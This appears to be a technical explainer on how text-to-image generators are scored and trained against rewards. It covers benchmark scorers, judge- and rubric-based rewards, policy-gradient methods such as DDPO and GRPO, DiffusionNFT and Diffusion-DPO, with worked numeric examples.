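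The benchmark's own score is 1 if every element of an image is right and 0 otherwise. Our picture of three people gets 0 from the benchmark but 0.75 from the counting rule that Liu and colleagues added for training in *Flow-GRPO*. Such partial credit helps when a generator rarely succeeds. If every attempt at a prompt fails, binary scoring gives them all 0, so training can't favour the closer ones. The counting rule scores three people higher than two, but it gives three and five the same score, and hands don't affect it.

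A count changes in whole steps, such as from three to four, so it has no useful gradient. Lamba and colleagues describe one workaround, called LaSRO, which trains a network to predict the reward from the image's latent. The network is differentiable, but it introduces its own errors.

Rules are easy to inspect, but their accuracy depends on the detector. In 2023, GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while annotators agreed with one another on 88%. It was known to be less reliable on overlapping objects, objects with holes, and clip art. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering generators, reports a much less favourable result, with GPT-5.5 accepting 190 of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong. That audit covered only rejected images and relied on another model's judgements, so it doesn't give an overall error rate.

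*SANEval* (2026) instead had four people rate 500 images, and GenEval's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with their ratings. GenEval wasn't built to check two of the five categories, shape and texture, but the correlation was −0.22 even for counting. The annotators largely agreed with one another, so noisy ratings probably don't explain the result. More likely, generators have improved so much that many of the remaining "failures" are mistakes by the detector. *SANEval*'s own score did only modestly better, with a correlation of 0.22 that fell to 0.10 when the researchers stopped rounding the average human rating.

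### Scores from a judge's yes or no

The VQAScore for our picture is the probability a vision-language model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows "four people waving". Lin and colleagues read this probability before the model produces a word, which gives a graded score instead of a yes or no.

The grade measures the judge's confidence, though, not how much of the prompt the image satisfies. If our picture gets 0.4, the judge may have counted three people and graded that as nearly right, or it may have failed to distinguish a shadow from a fourth person. The extra finger barely affects the grade because the question doesn't cover it.

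Judges of this kind improve when they use a better vision-language model. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, replaced the 2024 model behind VQAScore with newer ones and changed nothing else. On GenAI-Bench, a set of human ratings of how well images fit their prompts, the score's rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.63 with a small model and to 0.70 with a larger one.

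### Scores during denoising

All these rewards are computed after the last denoising step, so the credit-assignment problem remains. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that can score unfinished images. They took the denoiser from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, removed its last three layers and attached a small network that outputs a score. In training, they added noise to both images of a preference pair, at a randomly chosen level, and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the noisy versions. The label still refers to the finished images, so the score for a noisy latent predicts how people would judge the result.

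The forecast gets less accurate as noise increases. On the HPDv3 test set, the model picked the preferred image 74.0% of the time for clean images, 73.0% at step 500 of 1,000, and 65.1% at step 750. The score is therefore least reliable early in generation, when the layout of a picture takes shape. Accuracy also depended on starting from the pretrained denoiser, which at low resolution gave 71.9% after one pass through the data, compared with 63.0% after three passes for the same network with random starting weights.

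To train a generator, Zhang and colleagues sample several next latents from the current one and score each. They then subtract the group's average score and divide by the group's spread, which shows whether each step was better or worse than the alternatives. The generator's average HPSv3 score rose from 8.95 to 10.28, compared with 10.07 when the same reward model scored only the final image. Training also converged in about 3.5 times fewer GPU-hours. However, the evaluation used only automatic scores, and the reward model had trained on much of the same preference data as the models that produced those scores.

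For the picture of three people, a step-wise reward could in principle penalise the early step where the fourth person failed to appear and the later step where the sixth finger appeared. Each penalty would indicate when the fault occurred, but still not what the fault was.

### Naming the faults

A developer who sees only that a score fell can't tell whether the generator got worse at counting or at drawing hands. Lamba and colleagues list interpretable reward modelling among the field's open problems. The most common approach to it is to split the judgement into questions. *TIFA* (2023) uses a language model to turn the prompt into multiple-choice questions. A vision model then answers them from the image, and the score is the share it gets right. Later versions use yes-or-no questions and average the probabilities of "yes".

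Suppose a judge gives our picture 0.98 for "Are there people?", 0.95 for "Are they waving?" and 0.05 for "Are there exactly four?" The separate scores show that the count is the problem, but their ordinary average, 0.66, hides it again. GenEval 2, a successor to GenEval, instead uses the geometric mean, as *UniEvo-VL* (2026) explains. Here that is the cube root of the product, about 0.36, so one clear failure lowers the score much more. Neither average reflects the extra finger, because no question asks about it.

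Many checklists also assume that the right answer is always "yes". That fails for a prompt such as "a street without cars" if the question is "Are there cars?" Ramos and colleagues fix this by having the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and scoring the agreement:

agreement = p_image · p_prompt + n_image · n_prompt

Here p is the probability of "yes" and n the probability of "no". If the probability of "yes" is 0.05 based on the image and 0.02 based on the prompt, and "no" takes the rest, the agreement is about 0.93. A checklist that expects "yes" would score this correct image 0.05. On a test in which the model picked the right caption out of four, many with negations, the change raised accuracy from 19% to 88%.

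Other methods generate their own criteria. *RubricRM* (2026) trains a model to produce a rubric for each prompt, with a weight for every criterion and a description of each score level. The model then scores two images on each criterion and selects the one with the higher weighted sum.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) learns one rubric for all prompts from 256 preference pairs. A vision-language model generates explanations of why people preferred one image in each pair and turns them into general rules. A judge then gives every image a probability of "yes" for every rule. The reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities. The weights are fitted by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The method then finds pairs that the rubric still ranks wrongly and writes new rules to cover them.

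A written critique is more flexible than a fixed list of criteria, because it can mention a sixth finger even if the list doesn't cover fingers. But a critique affects training only if it changes a number. The evaluator in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), for example, adds a short rationale to its answers, but only the answers count towards the score. With a rubric, anyone can check how the weighted sum was calculated, but each number in it still comes from a network that nobody can fully inspect.

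### Do separate scores agree better with people?

Checklists do better than a single question about the whole prompt in some settings, usually by a small margin. Ramos and colleagues compared methods on three sets of human ratings, using the same vision-language model throughout. The usual yes-only checklist did better than the single question on one set (0.76 against 0.74) and worse on the other two (0.55 against 0.70, and 0.64 against 0.66). Averaging the single question with their improved checklist beat both on all three sets, but the gain over the better of the two was statistically clear on only one.

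Kao and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter judge on MMRB2, a preference benchmark that none of the compared methods trained on. Scoring images one at a time, the judge chose the preferred image in 26.5% of pairs without the learned rubric and 62.5% with it. Most of the gain comes from ties, which counted as wrong, because the plain judge often gave both images the same score. Counting each tie as half right raises the plain judge to 58.0%.

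The rubric also beat HPSv3, which scored 59.4%, but on HPSv3's own test set the rubric scored 63.9% and HPSv3 scored 74.0%. This suggests that explicit criteria transfer better to new kinds of image, while a network trained on many comparisons judges familiar kinds better. With a much stronger judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the best rubric reached 71.4%, barely above the 70.8% that the same judge got by comparing the two images without a rubric. A good enough judge may not need a rubric to choose correctly, but the rubric still shows developers how the judge reached its choice.

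### Are they harder to exploit?

Kao and colleagues show an example in which the prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 training steps on HPSv3, the generator added a person, and the image still got a high score. Training with the rubric kept the requested scene. On one benchmark of short prompts, HPSv3 training lowered the generator's result from 61.0% to 58.8%, while rubric training raised it to 62.7%. When 30 annotators chose among four options, they picked the rubric-trained model's image 44.8% of the time. The study used only 20 prompts, so it is weak evidence of how far the advantage extends.

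Ban and colleagues tested the parts of a combined reward on FLUX.2-dev, a generator with open weights. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original.

| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference score and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus checks for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |

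A checklist alone made the generator clearly worse. Its images lost detail because no question rewarded it. Adding the checklist to the preference score helped, but the generator could then score higher by including extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the trained model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The additional checks discourage this, but Ban and colleagues apply them only to prompts that call for strict adherence. Applying them to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%.

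These comparisons come from AI judges and single training runs, and the team used the same prompts to choose the best of five saved versions. On Arena's public leaderboard, where people are the judges, the full recipe raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 points, which means people would prefer the new model to the old one about 60% of the time.

Several scores still have to be combined into one before training can use them. Ban and colleagues rescale each score to the same average and spread, then add them with equal weights. If our picture is 1.5 units above average on preference because of its good lighting, and 0.5 below on the checklist because of the missing person, its total is still positive, and training will make such pictures more likely.

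The main objection to lists is that they cover only the faults someone has thought of. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* gives the example of a prompt that figuratively calls a lawyer a shark. An image with a real shark in the courtroom would pass a check for whether a shark is present. Ban and colleagues had the same problem with their own system. When they examined 205 failures of their best model, they found two recurring faults that their questions had missed. The model added garbled lettering and turned requested illustrations into photographs. They could write detectors for these faults only after finding them this way.

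When a detector finds one of these faults, it cancels any positive preference reward for that image. The team also tried adding a bonus for avoiding the faults, but that gave the generator another score to optimize, and the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% when the detectors only cancelled rewards. Neither version improved on the 64.2% that the model had reached without detectors. The cancelling version produced cleaner text but lost to the original on many prompts where the earlier model had not.

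One response is to keep a broad score alongside the list. *DynEval* (2026) rates image quality separately from fidelity to the prompt, so a malformed hand can lower the quality rating. In Ban and colleagues' system, only the preference score can reflect such a flaw, because neither detector checks hands. The sixth finger would therefore lower the reward only if enough voters had noticed similar hands.

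## Training a model to raise a score

Which training methods a developer can use depends on whether the reward is differentiable. If it is, the developer can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the score. A count from an object detector has no useful gradient, so the developer has to generate images, score them and make the better ones more likely. This approach also works for differentiable rewards, and most recent methods use it.

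### Weighting images by their reward

The simplest way to make a model produce higher-scoring images is to train it on its own output with the ordinary denoising loss, giving high-scoring images more weight. Kimin Lee's team tried one round of this in 2023. Black and colleagues, who call the approach reward-weighted regression, ran many rounds, each using new images from the latest model.

Suppose a model generates four images for a prompt, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. If each image is weighted by exp(r/0.2), where r is its score, and the weights are normalized to sum to one, the best image gets 89% of the weight, the middle two get about 4.5% each and the worst gets 1.6%. Because even the worst image has a positive weight, training never pushes the model away from it, and only pulls the model more strongly towards the better images.

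The theory behind these weights assumes a loss that measures likelihood exactly. The denoising loss is only a bound on likelihood, so the method optimizes the reward only very approximately. Black and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with rewards for small files, large files and attractive images. It did clearly worse on all three than their own method for the same number of scored images. Generating new samples more often improved results up to a point, then made them worse. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness on a newer flow model, where reward-weighted training did not improve over time.

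### A policy gradient over denoising steps

Black and colleagues' own method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), uses the view of denoising as a chain of decisions. It aims to raise J, the average reward over the model's images. Write τ for a whole trajectory from pure noise to finished picture, and p(τ) for its probability. J is the sum of p(τ) · r over all trajectories, and the model's weights affect only p(τ). Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

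∇J = E[r · ∇ log p(τ)]

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting noise times the probability of each denoising step. The starting noise doesn't depend on the weights, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

∇J = E[r · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)]

Each step draws from a Gaussian with a fixed spread, and the network computes its mean. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean points towards the value the sampler drew, which is the mean plus that step's random noise. A high reward therefore moves the mean in the direction of the noise that led to a good picture. The reward enters the formula only as a number, so it can come from a detector, a file size or a person.

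Training on most raw rewards would be inefficient. PickScore gives typical images about 22, so the update from each sampled image would raise that image's probability, and only small differences between the updates would distinguish better images from worse ones. Developers therefore subtract an average reward first. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇ log p averages to zero over the model's own samples, but makes the estimate much less noisy. The adjusted reward is called the advantage, A. Black and colleagues keep a running average and spread of the rewards for each prompt, subtract the average and divide by the spread.

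### Why developers clip the update

Generating images takes a lot of computation, so developers want to update the weights several times on each batch. After the first update, though, the images come from a slightly outdated model. The correction is a ratio, ρ, which is the probability of a denoising step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the two models differ too much, the corrected estimate becomes unreliable. DDPO therefore borrows a clipped objective from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

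min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

With ε = 0.1 and a good image with A = 1, the objective rises as ρ goes from 1 to 1.1 and then stays flat, so training stops making that step more likely. For a bad image with A = −1, the objective goes flat once ρ falls to 0.9. If an update mistakenly makes the bad image more likely, with ρ = 1.3, the minimum is −1.3 rather than −1.1, so the objective isn't flat and training can still undo the mistake.

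Black and colleagues needed ε = 0.0001, far smaller than usual in reinforcement learning. In each round of training, they generated 256 images and updated the model four times.

They also had to change how training handles classifier-free guidance, the usual method of strengthening the prompt's influence by running the denoiser with and without the prompt. When they trained only the estimate made with the prompt, image quality fell quickly after the first round, probably because the guidance strength no longer suited the changed model. Training the combined, guided estimate solved the problem but requires running the network twice for every step.

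DDPO can improve a model on a prompt only if some of the model's images for that prompt score higher than others. The pretrained model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing. The model did improve on it when Black and colleagues trained on many animals and activities together, because what it learned from easier prompts carried over.

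Memory can also be a problem. An implementation that sums the log-probabilities of all denoising steps before computing a gradient has to store the network's intermediate results for every step. In the 2026 book *Reinforcement Learning*, memory limits restricted a DDPO baseline to two denoising steps.

### Comparing images within a group

A running average for each prompt works only if training returns to the same prompts. DDPO's experiments used at most 398. PPO normally solves this by training a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward, but the critic takes up memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from work on language models, needs neither. The model generates a group of images for one prompt and compares each with the rest:

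Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The four images that scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last image more likely and the other three less likely, whereas reward weighting pulled the model towards all four. The clipped objective is the same as before, usually with a KL penalty added.

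A score of 0.4 counts against an image in this group but would count in its favour if the others had scored 0.1. If all four images score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason partial credit helps on hard prompts.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu and colleagues) brought this method to flow models, with 24 images in each group. The paper gives the formula above, but *CANDOR* (Lee and colleagues) points out that the released code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Flow-Map GRPO* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) also divides by the whole batch's standard deviation.

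The choice matters when a group's images have nearly equal scores. Scores of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41 under the printed formula, almost as strong as in the first example. Dividing instead by a batch standard deviation of 0.3 gives only −0.07, 0, 0 and 0.07. The printed formula therefore amplifies tiny differences much more, and these may be errors in the reward.

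### Adding randomness to a flow model

GRPO compares different outcomes and needs the probability of each step. A flow model's usual sampler is deterministic after the starting noise, so it provides little variation in outcomes and little information about step probabilities. *Flow-GRPO* replaces that sampler's ordinary differential equation (ODE) with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at every step. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that DanceGRPO, also from 2025, uses the same conversion.

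Adding noise alone would leave the images too noisy for the network, so the sampler also has to remove more of the existing noise. With v for the network's velocity and h for the step size, one step is

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h · [v + (σ²/2t) · (xₜ + (1 − t) · v)] + σ√h · ξ

Here ξ is fresh Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. Without the terms in σ, this is the ordinary step backwards along the velocity.

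The noisy image xₜ is (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, and v estimates ε − x₀, so xₜ + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the noise ε. The correction subtracts a little more of that noise. The noise in the image has variance t², and the subtraction lowers that variance by about σ²h. The fresh noise adds σ²h back. When the steps are small, images at each noise level have the same distribution as under the ODE, so the pretrained network still receives the kind of input it was trained on.

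Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and spread, so developers can compute ρ. They add the noise only during training and go back to the deterministic sampler afterwards.

The amount of noise affects how well training works. In Liu and colleagues' tests on text rendering, a noise setting of 0.1 gave too little variety and slow progress. Raising it to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it again to 1.0 didn't help further. Much higher settings ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

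Training with 10 denoising steps instead of 40 was more than four times faster. The ten-step images had visible colour drift and blurred detail, but these defects did not lower the final reward, because GRPO uses only the differences between images that share them. Using five steps did not reliably save more time and sometimes slowed learning.

*Flow-GRPO* raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. It also raised the model's accuracy at rendering requested words from 0.59 to 0.92 when a text reader scored the images. Liu and colleagues also compared update rules at the same group size. GRPO did best, ahead of training on only the best image in each group, reward weighting, and preference training on the best and worst images. Preference training with regularly refreshed images came second.

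### Training on finished images

GRPO needs the noisy images along each trajectory and a sampler that produces Gaussian steps. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by using the standard training method for diffusion models, which adds noise to a clean image and has the network predict how to remove it.

The model generates several images for a prompt with any sampler. A judge scores them, and the method converts each score to a number r between 0 and 1:

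r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((score − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

With a scaling factor Z of 0.3, the four example images get r values of 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. Training then adds noise to each finished image, and the true velocity v from image to noise is known exactly. The loss is

r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_new and v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_new. The velocity v_old comes from the model that generated the images, and v_new from the model in training. This β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.

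With β = 1, v⁺ is the new model's velocity, and v⁻ is its reflection across the old model's velocity. For a bad image, the loss moves v⁻ toward that image's velocity, which moves the new model's velocity in the opposite direction. Suppose a noisy image could equally well come from a good picture with r = 1 and a velocity of 3 or from a bad one with r = 0 and a velocity of 1. The old model predicts the average, 2. The reflection of v_new is then 4 − v_new, and both parts of the loss reach zero at v_new = 3. With β = 0.1, they reach zero only at v_new = 12, so a smaller β pushes the new model much further from the old one. Zheng and colleagues found that values near 1 gave stable training, and they sometimes used 0.1 to make the reward rise faster.

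None of this requires the probability of a trajectory, so developers can discard the intermediate images and use fast, accurate samplers that GRPO can't use. Images from a slightly older model need no correction by ρ, but how far that model lags behind the latest version still matters. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the sampling model with the latest version after every round, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed. When the sampling model followed too slowly, training took impractically long, so they let it follow closely at first and more slowly later.

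The term for bad images was essential, because rewards collapsed almost at once without it. This is consistent with the weakness of reward weighting. However, Liu and colleagues got steady gains from training on only the best image in each group, so the collapse may depend on other settings.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *DiffusionNFT* raised the GenEval score to 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds, while *Flow-GRPO* needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, *DiffusionNFT* was 3 to 25 times faster in running time.

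Zheng and colleagues measure the GenEval gain from 0.24, the untrained model's score without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, that model already scores 0.63, so more than half of the gain only matches what guidance achieves without this training. However, the trained model no longer needs guidance, which halves the number of network runs per image. Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards. It scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text rendering, and did better on PickScore than a *Flow-GRPO* model trained on PickScore alone.

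### How the successors compare

Several methods keep GRPO but assign credit more precisely than *Flow-GRPO*, which applies the same advantage to every denoising step and every part of the picture. TempFlow-GRPO branches trajectories partway through and weights steps by their noise level. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives different advantages to different regions. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects the reward, so the reward must be differentiable. The strongest effects were often in parts of the background unrelated to the prompt, so the method gives those regions less weight and the rest more.

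The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, including figures from *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) and one for DGPO, another group-based method.

| Method | GenEval score | Training steps | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 4,800 | Yang and colleagues |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 5,600 | Nahim and colleagues |
| DGPO | 0.93 | 2,000 | Yang and colleagues |
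| TempFlow-GRPO | 0.94 | 3,000 | Yang and colleagues |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 0.97 | 3,800 | Nahim and colleagues |
| SGA-Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 1,800 | Yang and colleagues |
| DiffusionNFT, five rewards | 0.94 | 1,700 | Zheng and colleagues |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval reward only | 0.98 | about 1,000 | Zheng and colleagues |

These numbers are good evidence that later methods learn faster than *Flow-GRPO*, but weak evidence for how those later methods rank against each other. Yang and colleagues, for example, claim the best alignment at about the same speed as *DiffusionNFT*. Their table gives *DiffusionNFT* a score of 0.94 at 1,700 steps, which matches its run on five rewards. Its run on GenEval alone scored higher in fewer steps.

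Some of the speed that Zheng and colleagues attribute to training on finished images may come from dropping guidance. In Yang and colleagues' figures, *Flow-GRPO* scored 0.69 after 2,000 steps with guidance and 0.84 after 2,400 steps without it. The extra 400 steps probably don't explain the whole difference.

GenEval is also close to saturated for models trained on its prompts, according to *DeFlowCritic* (2026), which uses the score only for comparison with earlier work. Its main results come from two benchmarks that were not used to train its generator or its reward model.

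Training steps are also a poor measure of computation, because they differ in how many images they use and how much of each trajectory they train on. A typical round uses 48 prompts with 24 images each, or 1,152 images. A faster version of *Flow-GRPO*, which *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) uses in some experiments, trains on only one or two denoising steps of each trajectory. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier versions of the model and corrects for the difference between those versions and the current one with ratios like ρ. It matched the final performance of *Flow-GRPO* with an average of 34.2% as many training steps.

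The GPU time used for this training varies widely. *DeFlowCritic* used about 8 H100 GPU-hours to train a reward model that scores partly denoised latents, and about 90 more to train the generator with it. A GRPO run in *Flow-OPD* (2026) used about 1,600 H800 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for about 50 hours) to train one model on object, text and preference rewards together. The two runs had different goals, so the figures don't show which method is more efficient. Even the larger run used little compute compared with pretraining a modern image model.

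### Differentiating through the sampler

Training with a policy gradient relies on trial and error to find which changes to the model raise the reward. If the reward is differentiable, software can calculate these changes directly. It computes how the score changes with each pixel of the finished image, then works backwards through the decoder and every denoising step to the model's weights. Each image then shows how to adjust the weights instead of only providing a score, so this approach usually needs far fewer images.

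Computing the gradient through 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, because the software needs the network's intermediate results from all 50. It can store only some of them and recompute the rest, which saves memory but takes longer. The gradient can also grow out of control, because each step multiplies it by a factor. If each step enlarged it by 20%, 50 steps would multiply it by about 9,100.

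Three methods from 2023 deal with this. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, stops at a randomly chosen late step, jumps from there to an estimate of the finished image, and trains only through that jump. DRaFT generates the whole image but works backwards through only the last few steps, sometimes just one. AlignProp recomputes intermediate results so it can work further back, and randomly varies how many steps back it goes.

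Zheng and colleagues call this family of methods highly effective but note that, in practice, it tunes only the late steps, when little noise remains. By then the layout of the picture is mostly settled. A gradient from the last few steps can improve colour, texture and sharpness, but it contains little information about how to add a fourth person when the picture shows only three. Policy-gradient methods also train the early steps, but they don't identify which step caused a fault.

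A differentiable reward makes it easy to find small changes to an image that raise the score without improving the image. Training on such a reward can therefore lead to reward overoptimisation very quickly.

### Generators that take only a few steps

Many developers compress a finished model so that it generates an image in one to four steps. Working backwards through the whole sampler then needs much less memory, and training can adjust the first step, which sets the layout. LaSRO applies this approach to two-step models. Its surrogate, a learned stand-in for the reward, takes the latent as input, so the calculation doesn't have to pass through the decoder. The surrogate is reliable only for latents like those it learned from, so developers have to check that its predictions still match the real reward as training changes the generator.

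Policy gradients are harder to use on these models because the SDE conversion depends on small steps, over which the added noise has a simple Gaussian effect. Li and colleagues prove that the effect is generally not Gaussian over a long jump, because noise early in the jump changes the path that follows. In one of their solutions, the model jumps all the way to a finished image, then noise is added to bring it back to the intended noise level. This gives a Gaussian with a known mean and spread, so GRPO can proceed as usual. They trained fast versions of Flux this way with five sampling steps and raised scores for text rendering, PickScore and GenEval.

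Training on finished images avoids the problem, but it needs some translation. Some fast generators, called MeanFlow models, predict the average velocity over a long interval, while *DiffusionNFT* trains the velocity at one moment. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MeanFlowNFT*, use an exact relation between the two:

velocity at t = average velocity from s to t + (t − s) · rate of change of that average

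The method calculates the velocity on the left from the model's own predictions and applies the *DiffusionNFT* loss to it. The sampler still uses the average velocity, so generation stays fast. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the resulting model outperformed earlier reward-trained few-step models on six of eight measures. A video model trained this way scored 84.33 on a general quality benchmark with four steps, compared with 82.57 for a different reward-trained model that used 50.

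### Leaving the weights alone

Developers can also raise a score without any training, by steering the sampler or by generating several images and keeping the best.

The simplest form of steering is stronger classifier-free guidance. Lee and colleagues varied its strength from 4.5 to 13 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The GenEval score peaked at 0.69 and text rendering levelled off at 0.64, while PickScore fell at the higher settings. Training achieved higher scores than guidance on both tasks, reaching 0.70 on text rendering with CANDOR and 0.94 on GenEval with the object detector.

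A differentiable reward can steer the sampler more directly. Universal guidance, one such method, estimates the finished image at each step, calculates how to raise that estimate's reward and adjusts the noisy image accordingly. Black and colleagues compared it with DDPO on the prompt "wolf", using an automatic aesthetic score as the reward. The base model averaged 5.95, universal guidance 6.14 and the DDPO-trained model 6.63. Universal guidance took almost two minutes per image and the trained model took four seconds, a difference of about 32 GPU-hours over 1,000 images.

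The comparison covers one prompt and 50 images, and it uses settings recommended for a different task. Steering methods have also improved since 2023. Their extra computation is harder to avoid, because steering repeats it for every image, whereas training does most of its computation once.

Selecting the best of several images is slower than making a single attempt, but it needs no gradient and works with any generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gets 24% of GenEval's position prompts right. If every prompt had the same 24% chance, four attempts would include a correct image 67% of the time, and 16 attempts 99% of the time. Real prompts vary in difficulty, and extra attempts help little on those the model almost never gets right. The judge also has to recognise the correct image. *Flow-GRPO* trained the same model to get 99% of position prompts right with a single attempt each.

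With selection, developers can change the reward for each request, for instance to suit one user's taste, without keeping a separate model. Selection also limits how far the results can move from the reference model, because choosing the best of 16 images can make any particular image at most 16 times as likely. The same limit applies to a rare kind of bad image that the judge mistakenly rewards, whereas a long training run can make such an image thousands of times as likely.

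## Learning from preferences without a reward model

The training methods described so far need something that can score every new image. A preference loss trains the generator directly and needs only a set of preference pairs. Rafael Rafailov's team developed the best-known one, direct preference optimisation (DPO), for language models in 2023. Bram Wallace's team adapted it to image models as Diffusion-DPO.

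### The implicit reward

DPO starts from the best possible solution to the shared objective, p = q · exp(r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, c) = β · log(p(x | c)/q(x | c)) + β · log Z(c)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for images that the trained model produces more often than the reference model, and negative for images it produces less often. In the earlier example with two pictures and β = 0.5, picture B's share rose from 0.10 to 0.45 and picture A's fell from 0.90 to 0.55, so their implicit rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. These values differ from the true rewards of 1 and 0, but the gap between the two pictures is still 1.

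The Bradley–Terry model needs only that gap. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so log Z(c) cancels. Putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for a winner w and a loser l:

−log σ(β · log(p(w)/q(w)) − β · log(p(l)/q(l)))

Developers minimise this loss by changing the generator's weights, which fits a reward to people's choices and trains the generator on that reward in one step. The algebra is exact if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and training reaches the optimum.

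### From image probabilities to denoising errors

DPO needs p(w), the probability that the model generates an image w, which nobody can compute for a diffusion model because too many paths lead to the same image. Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem in four steps, most of which lose some accuracy. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the main steps.

The first step replaces the image with its whole path from noise to image. The KL penalty then applies to paths, which gives the same upper bound as in DPOK. An image's implicit reward becomes the average of β · log(p(path)/q(path)) over the paths that could have led to it. As in DDPO, this logarithm is a sum with one term for each of the T denoising steps.

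That sum equals T times the average over steps, but the average is inside the function −log σ. The function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the average margin is never larger than the average of the losses. For example, if two steps had margins of 3 and −1, the loss at their average would be 0.31 and the average of their losses would be 0.68. Diffusion-DPO minimises the average of the losses because it can then train on one randomly chosen step at a time.

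Training still needs the noisy images that the model would have produced while generating w. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) explains that sampling them is intractable. Wallace's team instead added noise to the finished image, as in pretraining. The two procedures match only if the model reverses the noising process perfectly, so the approximation may get worse as training moves the model away from its starting point. The resulting loss is also no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original loss.

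Finally, each step is Gaussian, so its log ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. The derivation in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) treats part of this weight as 1. Developers usually fold whatever remains into a single constant, B, together with β and T. The loss is then

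−log σ(B · [(f_w − e_w) − (f_l − e_l)])

Here e is the trained model's squared error when it estimates the noise in an image, and f is the frozen reference model's squared error on the same noisy image. Each inner bracket is the trained model's improvement over the reference. Training therefore increases its improvement on the winner relative to the loser. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends adding the same noise to both images, which makes the comparison less random.

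### A better loss from two worse predictions

Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.10 on both images in a pair, and training raises the error to 0.11 on the winner and 0.14 on the loser. The improvements are −0.01 and −0.04, so the gap is 0.03. With B = 100, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05 and the implied chance that people prefer the winner rises from 50% to 95%, even though the model now denoises both images worse than before.

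A model that lowered the winner's error to 0.08 and raised the loser's to 0.11 would be better but have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two errors. When a model becomes less likely to produce either image, other images must become more likely, and the pair contains no information about whether those images are any good.

This happened when Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The errors on winners and losers both tended to rise, even as the gap between them moved in the intended direction. *DenseDPO* (2025), a paper on video models, found one way that good content gets damaged. It measured the errors of the image model Flux separately in blurred and clean regions. Even in the clean regions, the losing sample had the larger error, and the difference grew with the severity of the blur. Training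 that raises the loser's error can therefore also teach the model to draw the clean regions worse.

Fu and colleagues' remedy, SDPO, weakens the loser's part of each update when it would harm the winner. Suppose the winner's part of an update would lower the winner's error by 1 unit, and the loser's part would raise it by 2. Halving the loser's part leaves the winner's error unchanged. In general, they multiply the loser's part by

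λ = (1 − μ) · ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's output, and μ is a safety margin. They cap λ at 1, and set it to 1 when the gradients don't conflict. Using the gradients of all the weights would be more exact but made training 72% slower, whereas the output gradients add almost nothing.

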